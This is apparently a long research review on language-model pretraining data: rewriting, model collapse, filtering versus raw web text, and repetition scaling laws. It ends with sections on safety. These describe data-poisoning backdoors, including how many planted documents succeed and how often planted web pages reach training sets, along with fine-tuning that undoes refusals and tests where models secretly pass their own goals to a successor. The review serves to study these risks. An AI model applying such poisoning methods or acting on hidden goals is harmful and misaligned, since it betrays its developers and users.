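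FastText and BERT normally classify text rather than compose it. If the substitute only chooses which parts of a page to keep, Atlantic-CC's success is evidence for better extraction and filtering, but is little evidence for the value of new wording.

### Why rewriting may help

The best-supported explanation for why rewriting helps is that models recall a fact more easily when they have seen it worded in several ways. Experiments with invented biographies showed this effect, though in Lee and colleagues' tests on real documents, only changes of format helped much. Datology AI also found that rewriting in a single style helps early in training but then adds little more, while a mixture of styles keeps helping.

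Rewriting can also put more information in each token. A model learns almost nothing from two of the ferry page's three lines, whereas nearly every clause of the rephrased version states a fact. Lengthening pages puts less information in each token. When Datology AI had models write continuations of web documents, training on the extra text was little better than repeating the originals.

A third possible benefit of rewriting is that it makes the text more like what a model handles in use. Only 2.7 per cent of web text is conversational, but people mostly use these models by talking to them. Adding more natural conversation improved Datology AI's models modestly, and the gains soon levelled off, so a change of format can't explain most of BeyondWeb's results.

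### Model collapse

If language models each train on text generated by the one before, errors may build up until the text is useless. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by repeatedly fine-tuning a small language model on the previous version's output. Rare content disappeared first, and later versions produced repetitive nonsense.

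Sampling alone can remove rare facts from generated text. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a particular island, and a model learns this exact proportion and then writes a thousand documents. The chance that none of them mentions the island is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none does, the next model, trained only on those documents, cannot learn that the island exists.

The remedy is to keep the original text. Shumailov and colleagues found much less deterioration when they kept a tenth of it in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old data each round with adding the new data to it. In a simple linear model where the result can be calculated, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the first-round error if the data is replaced, but never more than π²/6 (about 1.6) times if it accumulates. The paper's experiments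 with language models showed the same contrast.

Current rewriting is much closer to the safe case, because rephrasers start from existing web pages and developers mix the output with ordinary web text. Yu and colleagues also checked their corpus for repetition. At equal length, a larger share of its three-word and five-word sequences were distinct than in the corpora from rival pipelines. But this check covered only one round of rewriting, and the theory is about many rounds.

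A harder problem is that developers may not know which web pages were written by people. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes running an AI-text detector on samples of Common Crawl. In the July 2026 crawl, 35 per cent of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI writing or editing. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, so this figure rests on at most about 1,500 pages from a sample of 10,000, and they may not be typical. The detector also misjudges some pages. Even so, a developer who generates no text will still train on a good deal of AI writing. Crawls from before late 2022 are still available and contain mostly human writing, but they have nothing about later events.

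### Copied errors and borrowed knowledge

A generator that has learned something false can repeat it in thousands of documents, and such consistent errors don't average out. Rephrasing reduces this risk by taking the facts from an existing page, but the rephraser can still drop a qualifier such as "except Sunday". Yu and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.89 out of 1 between their rewritten pages and the originals. One wrong number or missing exception would hardly change that score, so a high score is weak evidence of accuracy. Generated text can also pass on traits of its generator that a reader wouldn't notice, as the section on harmful text explains.

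Sceptics also suspect that synthetic text works through distillation, in which a smaller model learns what a larger one knows by training on its output. If so, it would be of little use to a developer trying to surpass the best model. Datology AI tested this by having a model summarise web pages, which adds little outside knowledge. Training on the summaries worked nearly as well as training on Cosmopedia, which a large model had written from its own knowledge, so density seems to explain most of Cosmopedia's benefit. The company also found that rephrasers with 8 billion parameters were barely better than those with 3 billion, and that a better model didn't reliably produce better training text.

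This is good evidence against distillation as the main explanation for rephrasing, though it comes from a company with a product to sell. ReScraper is a less clear case. Yu and colleagues emphasise that a curator with 0.6 billion parameters improved models several times its size, but it had learned which pages to keep by imitating a model with 27 billion parameters, far larger than any they trained.

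### Test questions in new words

Rewriting also makes it harder to keep benchmark questions out of the training text. A rephraser can turn "At what time does the ferry to the island leave on weekdays?" into "When can passengers catch the weekday boat?", and the 13-word matching that Held describes will miss it. A generator may also have memorised test questions during its own training and reproduce them even without a source text.

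Tests on text that was never public avoid the problem, because a rewriting model can't leak material it has never seen. The coding-model company Magic, for example, measures bits per byte on private code. A gain on such a test would be better evidence for rewriting than a higher score on a public exam.

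## The case for leaving the web unfiltered

Selection and rewriting both aim to keep a model from training on bad pages. Some researchers think a large enough model doesn't need this protection. They argue that if it trains for long enough, it learns to tell junk from useful text by itself and can still learn anything useful in the poor pages. A filter would then mostly throw away text the model could have used.

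The best-known precedents still filter the web. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. A year later, it used a quality classifier to choose pages for GPT-3, as Nait Saada and colleagues note. In 2023 the RefinedWeb paper reported that models trained on web text alone could outperform models trained on curated collections. This result supports using web text instead of hand-picked sources, but RefinedWeb's rules still discard most of the web.

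*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested the stronger claim by training on unfiltered Common Crawl text.

### Raw text against five filters

The team wanted to know which training set gives the best model when computing is free. For a dataset D, they looked for

L*(D) = the lowest loss reachable with D, over all model sizes and lengths of training

The researchers couldn't train on the DCLM team's whole pool of 240 trillion tokens, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and filtered those. This kept the relative sizes of the filtered and unfiltered versions the same as in the full pool. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on these datasets, usually for many passes. Even in the unfiltered versions, a program had already extracted the text from the HTML.

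The table shows what each filter leaves of the smallest sample.

| Filter | Pages it keeps | Share of tokens | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 100% | 670 million |
| Stop words | Those with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Those without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Those that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
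| RefinedWeb's rules | Those that pass all three filters above and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM's full method | The best of the remainder, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

The team scored the models by their average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia. All three are fairly clean English text, so any bias in the test should favour the filtered training sets.

A 15-million-parameter model trained on the raw sample did worse than models of the same size trained on the output of any of the first four filters, and it showed no sign of catching up after 100 billion tokens. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the raw sample started out worse but eventually beat those trained on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models did so sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw sample, and larger models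 would probably have reached a lower one. Scores on three easy benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

One objection is that the strict filters left almost nothing to train on. A training run of 10 billion tokens passes over the raw sample about 15 times, the RefinedWeb version 115 times and the DCLM version about 700 times. To check whether this mattered, the team applied the DCLM method to a larger sample, which left 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. Large enough models still did better when trained on the raw sample. However, a run of 10 billion tokens still passes over that larger DCLM set 100 times, far more repetition than any developer with the whole web to draw on would need.

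It's also unclear how much of the extra text was junk. The English filter removes nearly 72 per cent of the tokens, and much of that is presumably ordinary writing in other languages. The experiment shows that the discarded text helped with English, but some of that help may have come from good pages in Spanish or German.

### Adding junk on purpose

To test text of known quality, Mohri and colleagues mixed two kinds of junk into the raw sample. The first was random sequences drawn from 10,000 invented "words" of three to eight random letters. The second was additional Common Crawl pages with the words on each page shuffled. At most, they added eight times as much shuffled text as real text, so only about a tenth of the pages were intact.

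The smallest model got worse with either shuffled pages or random strings in its training data. At 330 million parameters, the models trained with shuffled pages overtook the one trained without them after about 11 billion tokens, except when the shuffled text outnumbered the real text eight to one. That model's loss was still falling when the team stopped training at 100 billion tokens. The random strings mostly didn't help, but they did less harm to larger models.

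Shuffled pages can help because they still contain information. If the words of "The capital of France is Paris" are shuffled, "France" and "Paris" are still close together, and a model can learn that they are related. The pages were also new to the model. So the result is good evidence that a large model can learn from very damaged text, but it doesn't show that damaging text is harmless. A fair test of that would compare them with the same pages unshuffled, which would surely help more.

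One result suggests that the models separate the two kinds of text. When trained on twice as much shuffled text as real text, the 330-million model predicted ordinary pages better on average than the model trained on the raw sample alone, but it had no such advantage on the first word. The first word comes before any evidence of whether the page is shuffled, so the model has to allow for both possibilities.

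### Why size would matter

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of this. A linear model has to predict outputs for several kinds of input, which they call tasks, and each task follows a pattern of its own. The model's rank, *r*, is the number of independent patterns it can represent. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the patterns' importance in descending order, the lowest average error the model can reach is

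error = unavoidable noise + the sum of σⱼ² for every j greater than r

Suppose common grammar contributes 9 to this sum, a widespread advertising template contributes 4, and a rare but useful fact contributes 1. A model of rank 2 does best by learning the grammar and the template, which leaves no room for the fact. A model of rank 3 learns all three, so the template no longer displaces the fact. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that junk crowded useful facts out of small models.

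The result assumes that the inputs of different tasks never overlap, so the model can always tell an advertisement from an encyclopaedia entry. Whether real models can do this is part of the dispute. The mathematics also describes the best possible fit with unlimited data. It doesn't show how much longer a model has to train because of the junk, and that extra training is the main drawback for a developer.

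### False statements

Unlike random strings, a page stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen changes what should follow an ordinary sentence. The team expects a model of any size to learn the wrong capital if it trains on enough such pages.

A second mathematical model shows when a filter would help with this. It assumes that a large model gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the relevant training examples. Let *p* be the share of examples with the right answer, *c* the fraction of those that a filter keeps, and *w* the fraction of wrong examples that it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on the right answer by

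−ln( p + (1 − p) × w / c )

If half the examples are wrong and a filter removes only half of the wrong ones, the loss falls by 0.29. If 5 per cent are wrong, the same filter lowers it by only 0.03. On the same data, a strict filter that keeps 1 per cent of the right examples but 2 per cent of the wrong ones would raise the loss by 0.05. So a filter helps little where most pages are already right, and it can do damage if it keeps wrong examples at a higher rate than right ones. This can happen because quality classifiers have no direct way to check a claim.

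To estimate how often Common Crawl is wrong, the team searched it for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT5-mini judge each page. In world religions, an average of 5.89 pages supported the correct answer and none contradicted it. In astronomy, college biology and medical genetics, between 2 and 3 pages supported it and 0.14 to 0.23 contradicted it. Many more pages did neither, but of those that did one or the other, at least 92 per cent supported the correct answer.

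This result is reassuring about exam subjects, but the team chose subjects with rare keywords, which make relevant pages easy to find. Rumours rarely use terms from medical genetics, and a search on vaccines or elections could give a very different ratio. Such a search also wouldn't cover text planted to mislead a model, which the next section discusses.

### How much computing it would take

Mohri and colleagues measured how long a model has to train on raw text before it beats the best result from RefinedWeb's rules, and found that the training needed grows faster than the pool of text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion, so a pool 15 times as large took about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. A model with 80 million parameters never beat that result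 on the largest pool.

Training computation is usually counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a common approximation is

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The team used this to extend the trend to the full 240 trillion tokens, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from the model DeepSeek V4, or four passes over the pool. In both cases, the estimated crossing was near 10³⁰ FLOP.

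The two estimates agree less than they seem to. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters, using about 42 passes over the pool. With only four passes, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. For comparison, the largest K2-Horizon model has 0.375 trillion parameters.

Mohri and colleagues put the largest current training runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, citing xAI's Grok 4 from 2025. Newer models may have used more. The projected crossing is 2,000 times that figure and ten times the size of a run projected by 2030 in one forecast they cite. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that pretraining computation grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase takes about five and a half years. That is soon enough to take the crossing seriously but too far off to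 guide anyone training a model now, and Mohri and colleagues themselves expect filtering to stay important wherever computing is limited.

The figure is also very uncertain. The pools in the experiments differ in size by a factor of 15, and the projection extends them by a factor of 24,000. Some of the crossing points used in the projection were themselves extrapolated from shorter runs.

### Repeating good text instead

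A developer who runs out of good pages can train on them again. How often this is necessary depends on the model. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the most efficient use of a fixed amount of computing, according to the widely used Chinchilla rule, named after the model in a 2022 study. By that rule, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion tokens. Many developers use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

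The table compares that need with several existing collections and with 40 trillion tokens, the top of the range Held gives for recent open-weight models. The figure for RefinedWeb's rules comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi and colleagues, 2025).

| Text | Tokens available | Passes to reach 20 trillion | Passes to reach 40 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
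| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 15 | 31 |
| DCLM's final selection | 3.8 trillion | 5 | 11 |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| DCLM's pool after RefinedWeb's rules | 24 trillion | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| DCLM's raw pool | 240 trillion | 0.08 | 0.17 |

So the trillion-parameter model would make about five passes over DCLM's selection. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that the benefit of repeating text starts to diminish after about four passes, so five would be only slightly wasteful. Developers who want fewer repeats can use RefinedWeb's rules or FineWeb instead of the whole unfiltered web.

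Muennighoff's formula for the loss implies that further repetition never does harm, although his team had left out most of the runs in which it did. A newer formula by Lovelace and colleagues (2026) adds a penalty. For a model with N parameters that makes R passes over U different tokens,

loss = E + A / N^α + B / (U × R)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N / U^γ)^κ

The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the next two terms shrink as the model and the amount of training grow. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, which means learning the particular training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. It is zero for a single pass and grows with the number of passes and the size of the model.

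Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that a developer following the Lovelace recipe with 100 million tokens of text gets the lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Using more compute than that makes the model worse.

Much of that damage is avoidable. When Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens with ordinary settings, one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this with stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update and so discourages overfitting. The best value for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

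They did even better with ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of these methods. In a test on mathematical text, ensembles trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat a standard run on 73 billion. Baron and colleagues confirmed the general pattern by adding ensembles and adjusting weight decay to the size of the model and the number of passes over the data. At 10²⁰ FLOP, their loss was below 3.20 and still improving.

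These results strengthen the case for strict selection, because they show that a model can learn more from a small set of good pages. They also raise a doubt about Mohri's comparison. His team tried weight decay only between 0.1 and 0.5, while Kim and colleagues needed 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters. The learning rates also differed, and each update shrinks the weights by an amount that depends on the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. For Mohri's 330-million-parameter model, that product was at most about half of Kim's best value, even though the strictly filtered sets were smaller than Kim's and probably needed more shrinkage. The filtered models may therefore have overfitted more than necessary. The raw pool could still have produced better models, but perhaps later.

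Better settings may not eliminate the problem. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that even with carefully tuned weight decay, the penalty for having little distinct text grows with the size of the model, whereas the Chinchilla formula implies that it stays the same. Hiding random words in the input during part of the training also helped, but only about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, a modest gain compared with the amount that strict filters remove. If the penalty keeps growing, very large models will need more distinct text than the best tenth of the web contains.

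### Filters that loosen as computing grows

Developers can also choose how strictly to filter based on their computing budget. Goyal and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, which covers models that link images and text. With little computing, a small set of the best examples is enough, but with more, the model repeats them so often that fresh but poorer examples become more useful. Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this trade-off in language models in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. According to Mohri and colleagues, they found that repeating high-quality text could work better than using a larger, loosely filtered set when computing was limited, but they only speculated about very large budgets.

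Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best filter loosens even when no text repeats. They ranked pages by their similarity to practice questions from benchmarks, trained models on the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 per cent, and fitted a curve to the results:

best share to keep, in per cent = 0.00004 × FLOP^0.25

The curve gives 4 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 22 per cent at 10²³, close to the 3 and 30 per cent that did best among the four options. The 22 per cent figure is a projection, because the runs behind the curve stopped at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The results suggest that larger models can learn more from noisy but varied text.

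The formula reaches 100 per cent at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of the computing attributed to Grok 4, but Mizrahi and colleagues warn that it may not hold at such high shares. If it did, the point at which filtering stops helping would already have passed, whereas Mohri's projection puts it years ahead. Even then, 100 per cent would mean all of Nemotron-CC, which NVIDIA had already cleaned, deduplicated and partly rewritten. When Mizrahi and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and trained it for longer, as many developers do, the best share of data to keep rose much more slowly.

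Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend using quality classifiers, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and found no clear sign of it after allowing for noise. They think the difference comes from Mizrahi's extrapolation. The effect should appear in large models, so failing to find it clearly in small ones doesn't refute it, but this result leaves the evidence for it in language models thin.

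Filtering still helped at the largest scale Mizrahi and colleagues tested, where they trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. A model trained on data filtered only by RefinedWeb's rules scored 54.6 per cent on MMLU, and adding DCLM's quality classifier raised this to 63.1. The average over ten tests rose much less, from 63.3 to 64.8, and the classifier made the model slightly worse on two tests of trivia and other factual questions. A strict filter would have this effect if it removed pages with rare facts along with the junk.

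### What would settle it

Mohri and colleagues list several differences between their experiments and real training. They used only dense models, which use every parameter for every token. They think models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as the largest K2-Horizon model, may be less stable on poor text. They did no post-training, and their pool predates most AI writing on the web. They also left out synthetic text, which would probably push the crossing point higher if it acts as more good pages.

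Duplicates may matter more than Mohri and colleagues allow for. A small random sample contains few copies of the same page, but the full archive contains many. When Li and colleagues built CuraWeb, removing exact copies cut 184.9 billion English documents to 41.4 billion. If tokens shrink in the same proportion, 240 trillion tokens contain only about 54 trillion of distinct text. A developer who removed the copies first would have a smaller pool and, according to Mohri's trend, would need less compute to reach the crossing. But deduplication is itself a form of curation, so this would be an argument for a light filter.

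Developers are still looking for a compromise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes every filtering decision as a trade-off between quality and volume. Reflection started with 245 billion raw pages and split them into mathematics, code, science, other English text and other languages, so it could filter each group differently.

A decisive experiment would compare levels of filtering at a compute budget close to real use. A team could remove the duplicates from a pool of about a trillion tokens and train three models of the same modern design for the same number of FLOP. One would train on everything, one on the pages that pass RefinedWeb's rules, and one on the best tenth, repeated as needed with weight decay tuned for repetition. The team would then give all three the same post-training and test them on private text as well as benchmarks. It would have to repeat this at several budgets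 to find where one level of filtering overtakes another.

A first step that takes less compute is to use a pool of 100 billion tokens, ten times the largest so far, for which Mohri's trend already gives a prediction. If raw text overtakes the filtered versions at about the predicted point, even when repetition of the filtered text is well tuned, the estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP should be taken seriously. If raw text overtakes them much later or not at all, the small experiments probably measured how badly the filtered models overfitted.

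## False, harmful and planted text in the training data

Mohri and colleagues found that large models can tolerate a lot of junk in their training data, but they measured this mainly by average loss on ordinary English text. A model can have a low average loss and still give dangerous instructions or behave strangely when its input contains a rare phrase. Developers may therefore have to curate text for safety even where curation no longer improves ability.

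Whether a larger model helps depends on what is wrong with the text. A large enough model seems able to separate irrelevant text, such as shuffled pages, from the rest, but a model of any size is likely to learn a false claim if enough pages repeat it. Someone can also plant text to make a model behave in a certain way on inputs that ordinary pages never contain, so no true page contradicts the planted text.

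### Planted text

Planting text in a training set is known as data poisoning. Researchers mostly study backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Ordinary tests seldom include the trigger, so they can easily miss a backdoor.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, that would be nearly 6 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could place. If an attack's success depended on this share, models would become safer as their training sets grew.

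Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The rest, all at the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice that number. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training text and trained each configuration three times. The planted documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger, which the team could measure without post-training.

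The team measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. No backdoor succeeded with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

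A likely reason the number of planted documents matters more than their share is that, if the trigger appears only in them, they are the model's only evidence of what follows it, however much other text there is. More clean text gives the model longer to forget between exposures. But in the largest run, the planted documents were only about a billion tokens apart on average, and Chang and colleagues estimated that a newly learned fact takes about 100 billion tokens to fade. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

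The number of planted examples also mattered most when the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, where the planted behaviour was a hidden use of a software tool. But no run with fewer than 750 planted examples produced the backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data, and it became common only from about 1,000. So 250 isn't a universal threshold, and the number needed probably depends on the behaviour and the stage of training.

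Filters offer limited protection against planted text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13 per cent of attempts to plant text on public web pages would get the text into a filtered training set. At that rate, according to the paper, an automated campaign could place 250 documents. The paper also reports no sign that the planted text made pages less likely to pass quality filters.

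It's less clear whether a backdoor would survive until the public uses the model. Souly and colleagues did not test post-training and describe earlier evidence on it as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, and the rate depended on how they had mixed in the planted text. Their models trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, whereas the smaller Olmo 3 model trained on almost 850. A backdoor has more time to fade in a longer run, so the result may not carry over unchanged to current models.

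### Removing dangerous knowledge

Accurate text can also be harmful, for example if it helps someone make a biological weapon. Developers usually use post-training to teach the model to refuse requests for such help. The knowledge stays in the parameters, however, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can undo the refusals. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall the copies. Some researchers therefore want to remove the harmful text before pretraining.

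O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical words. The strict version dropped all of these, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9 per cent of those used in mid-training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged mid-training documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

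The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that experts consider related to weapons but safe to publish. The test is imperfect because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not clearly decline.

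The filtered models were also hard to retrain on the missing subject. The team fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of papers about it, in 10,000 updates, an attack more than ten times as long as those that earlier defences had withstood. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected only in post-training. The main alternative was circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

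Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge showed no significant loss. The two experiments used different models and questions. O'Brien and colleagues also preferred to remove too much rather than too little, while Anthropic chose a threshold that spared other abilities. Anthropic did not test whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge.

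Early evidence suggests that filtering a subject out of the training data becomes more effective as models grow, even though a larger model might be expected to work out what was removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models over a hundredfold range of scale, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the largest, filtering slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing would have. Filtering individual tokens also worked better than dropping whole documents, because it did less damage to other knowledge.

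### Objections to removing it

The most serious objection to filtering is that a user or a search tool can supply the missing material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But no combination of the two withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

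Filtering is still useful, though more against people who don't know what to look for than against experts who can already find the right paper. The model adds less to what those experts could do alone, although it may still help them understand the paper. O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage for companies that keep their models' parameters private. Such a company could train one model without the dangerous material and let only trusted scientists connect the model to a database of that material.

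Filters also make mistakes that are hard to predict. A large model following written instructions was the best classifier on Anthropic's artificial test documents. But when the team used it to double-check the chosen classifier's decisions on real pretraining text, a model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. The real documents probably differed too much from the test ones. A determined attacker could also restore the filtered-out knowledge by fine-tuning for longer than O'Brien and colleagues did. They argue that suitable text would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

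Filtering also removes useful science. The questions in WMDP-Bio cover viral vectors, for instance, which medical researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict filter mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem in the milder filter by replacing the documents they removed with other scientific ones, and they tested high-school and college biology separately. But such tests can't measure how well a filtered model would help a working virologist, whose questions are much closer to the deleted material.

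O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models falsehoods about the dangerous subject. They had another model rewrite the removed papers with errors and added the results to mid-training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores. The team suspects that the papers still taught the models enough biological vocabulary to exploit clues in the questions. The errors also varied from paper to paper, so the models had no consistent false account to learn.

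### When toxic text helps

Insults and hate speech are among the oldest reasons for filtering. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that models could produce toxic text even without a prompt, and that further training on cleaner text reduced this but did not eliminate it. The obvious remedy is to remove toxic text before pretraining.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether including toxic text in the training data makes the finished model better behaved. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens from C4, which its makers had already filtered for offensive words, and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, making up as much as 25 per cent of the mix. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one test, from 0 to 100.

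| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model that had trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model that had not, but it was less toxic after every treatment to reduce toxicity. Li and colleagues think that a model with few examples of toxicity represents it along directions that overlap with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. They think more examples lead the model to represent toxicity more distinctly. Consistent with this, simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the activations of a model that had trained on 4chan.

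Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model more, raising its loss on ordinary text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other model. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison, because the losses were nearly equal at 2.65 and 2.63. The difference in toxicity was still large. The models were small and trained on little text, and the benefit generally peaked when around 10 to 15 per cent of that text came from 4chan. An unfiltered web crawl already contains some abuse, so the experiment is a better argument against removing all of it than for adding more.

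This seems to contradict the case for filtering out dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because one concerns knowledge and the other propensity. Making a pathogen more infectious requires precise facts from a small number of documents, and a model that has never learned them can't easily reconstruct them. Being rude requires no special facts, and a model that can recognise rudeness is easier to train to avoid it. The distinction fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it by filtering both kinds of text from the training data of the same large model.

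*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle course, combining a safety filter with rewriting that puts unsafe material in a context explaining the danger. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models from this project and found that the models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. This is the result we would expect from the proposed distinction.

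### Stories about misbehaving AI

The web contains many novels, news stories and research papers about machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. A model trained on them might learn to expect AI assistants to behave this way, and then behave this way itself when acting as an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the developers' intentions.

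They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing about 9 per cent of the documents. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The test gave each model a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose between giving it the developers' goals and secretly giving it the model's own goals. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

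| Text about AI in training | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and the effect extended to situations the synthetic documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them made no difference in those other situations, and choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the models at 45 and 51 per cent may have had no strong leaning. Removing discussion of AI helped, but the filter removed neutral discussion and many other pages along with the frightening stories.

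The team then gave all four models the same post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, much as the 4chan models had become easier to correct. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of training gave nearly the same result after post-training as adding them throughout, so developers could use the method without starting again. The method lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

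These results are promising for an inexpensive intervention, but choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Each condition had only one training run. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, so more relevant examples might have removed the difference between conditions. The team also left out the reinforcement learning that most leading developers now use.

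### Harmless-looking text

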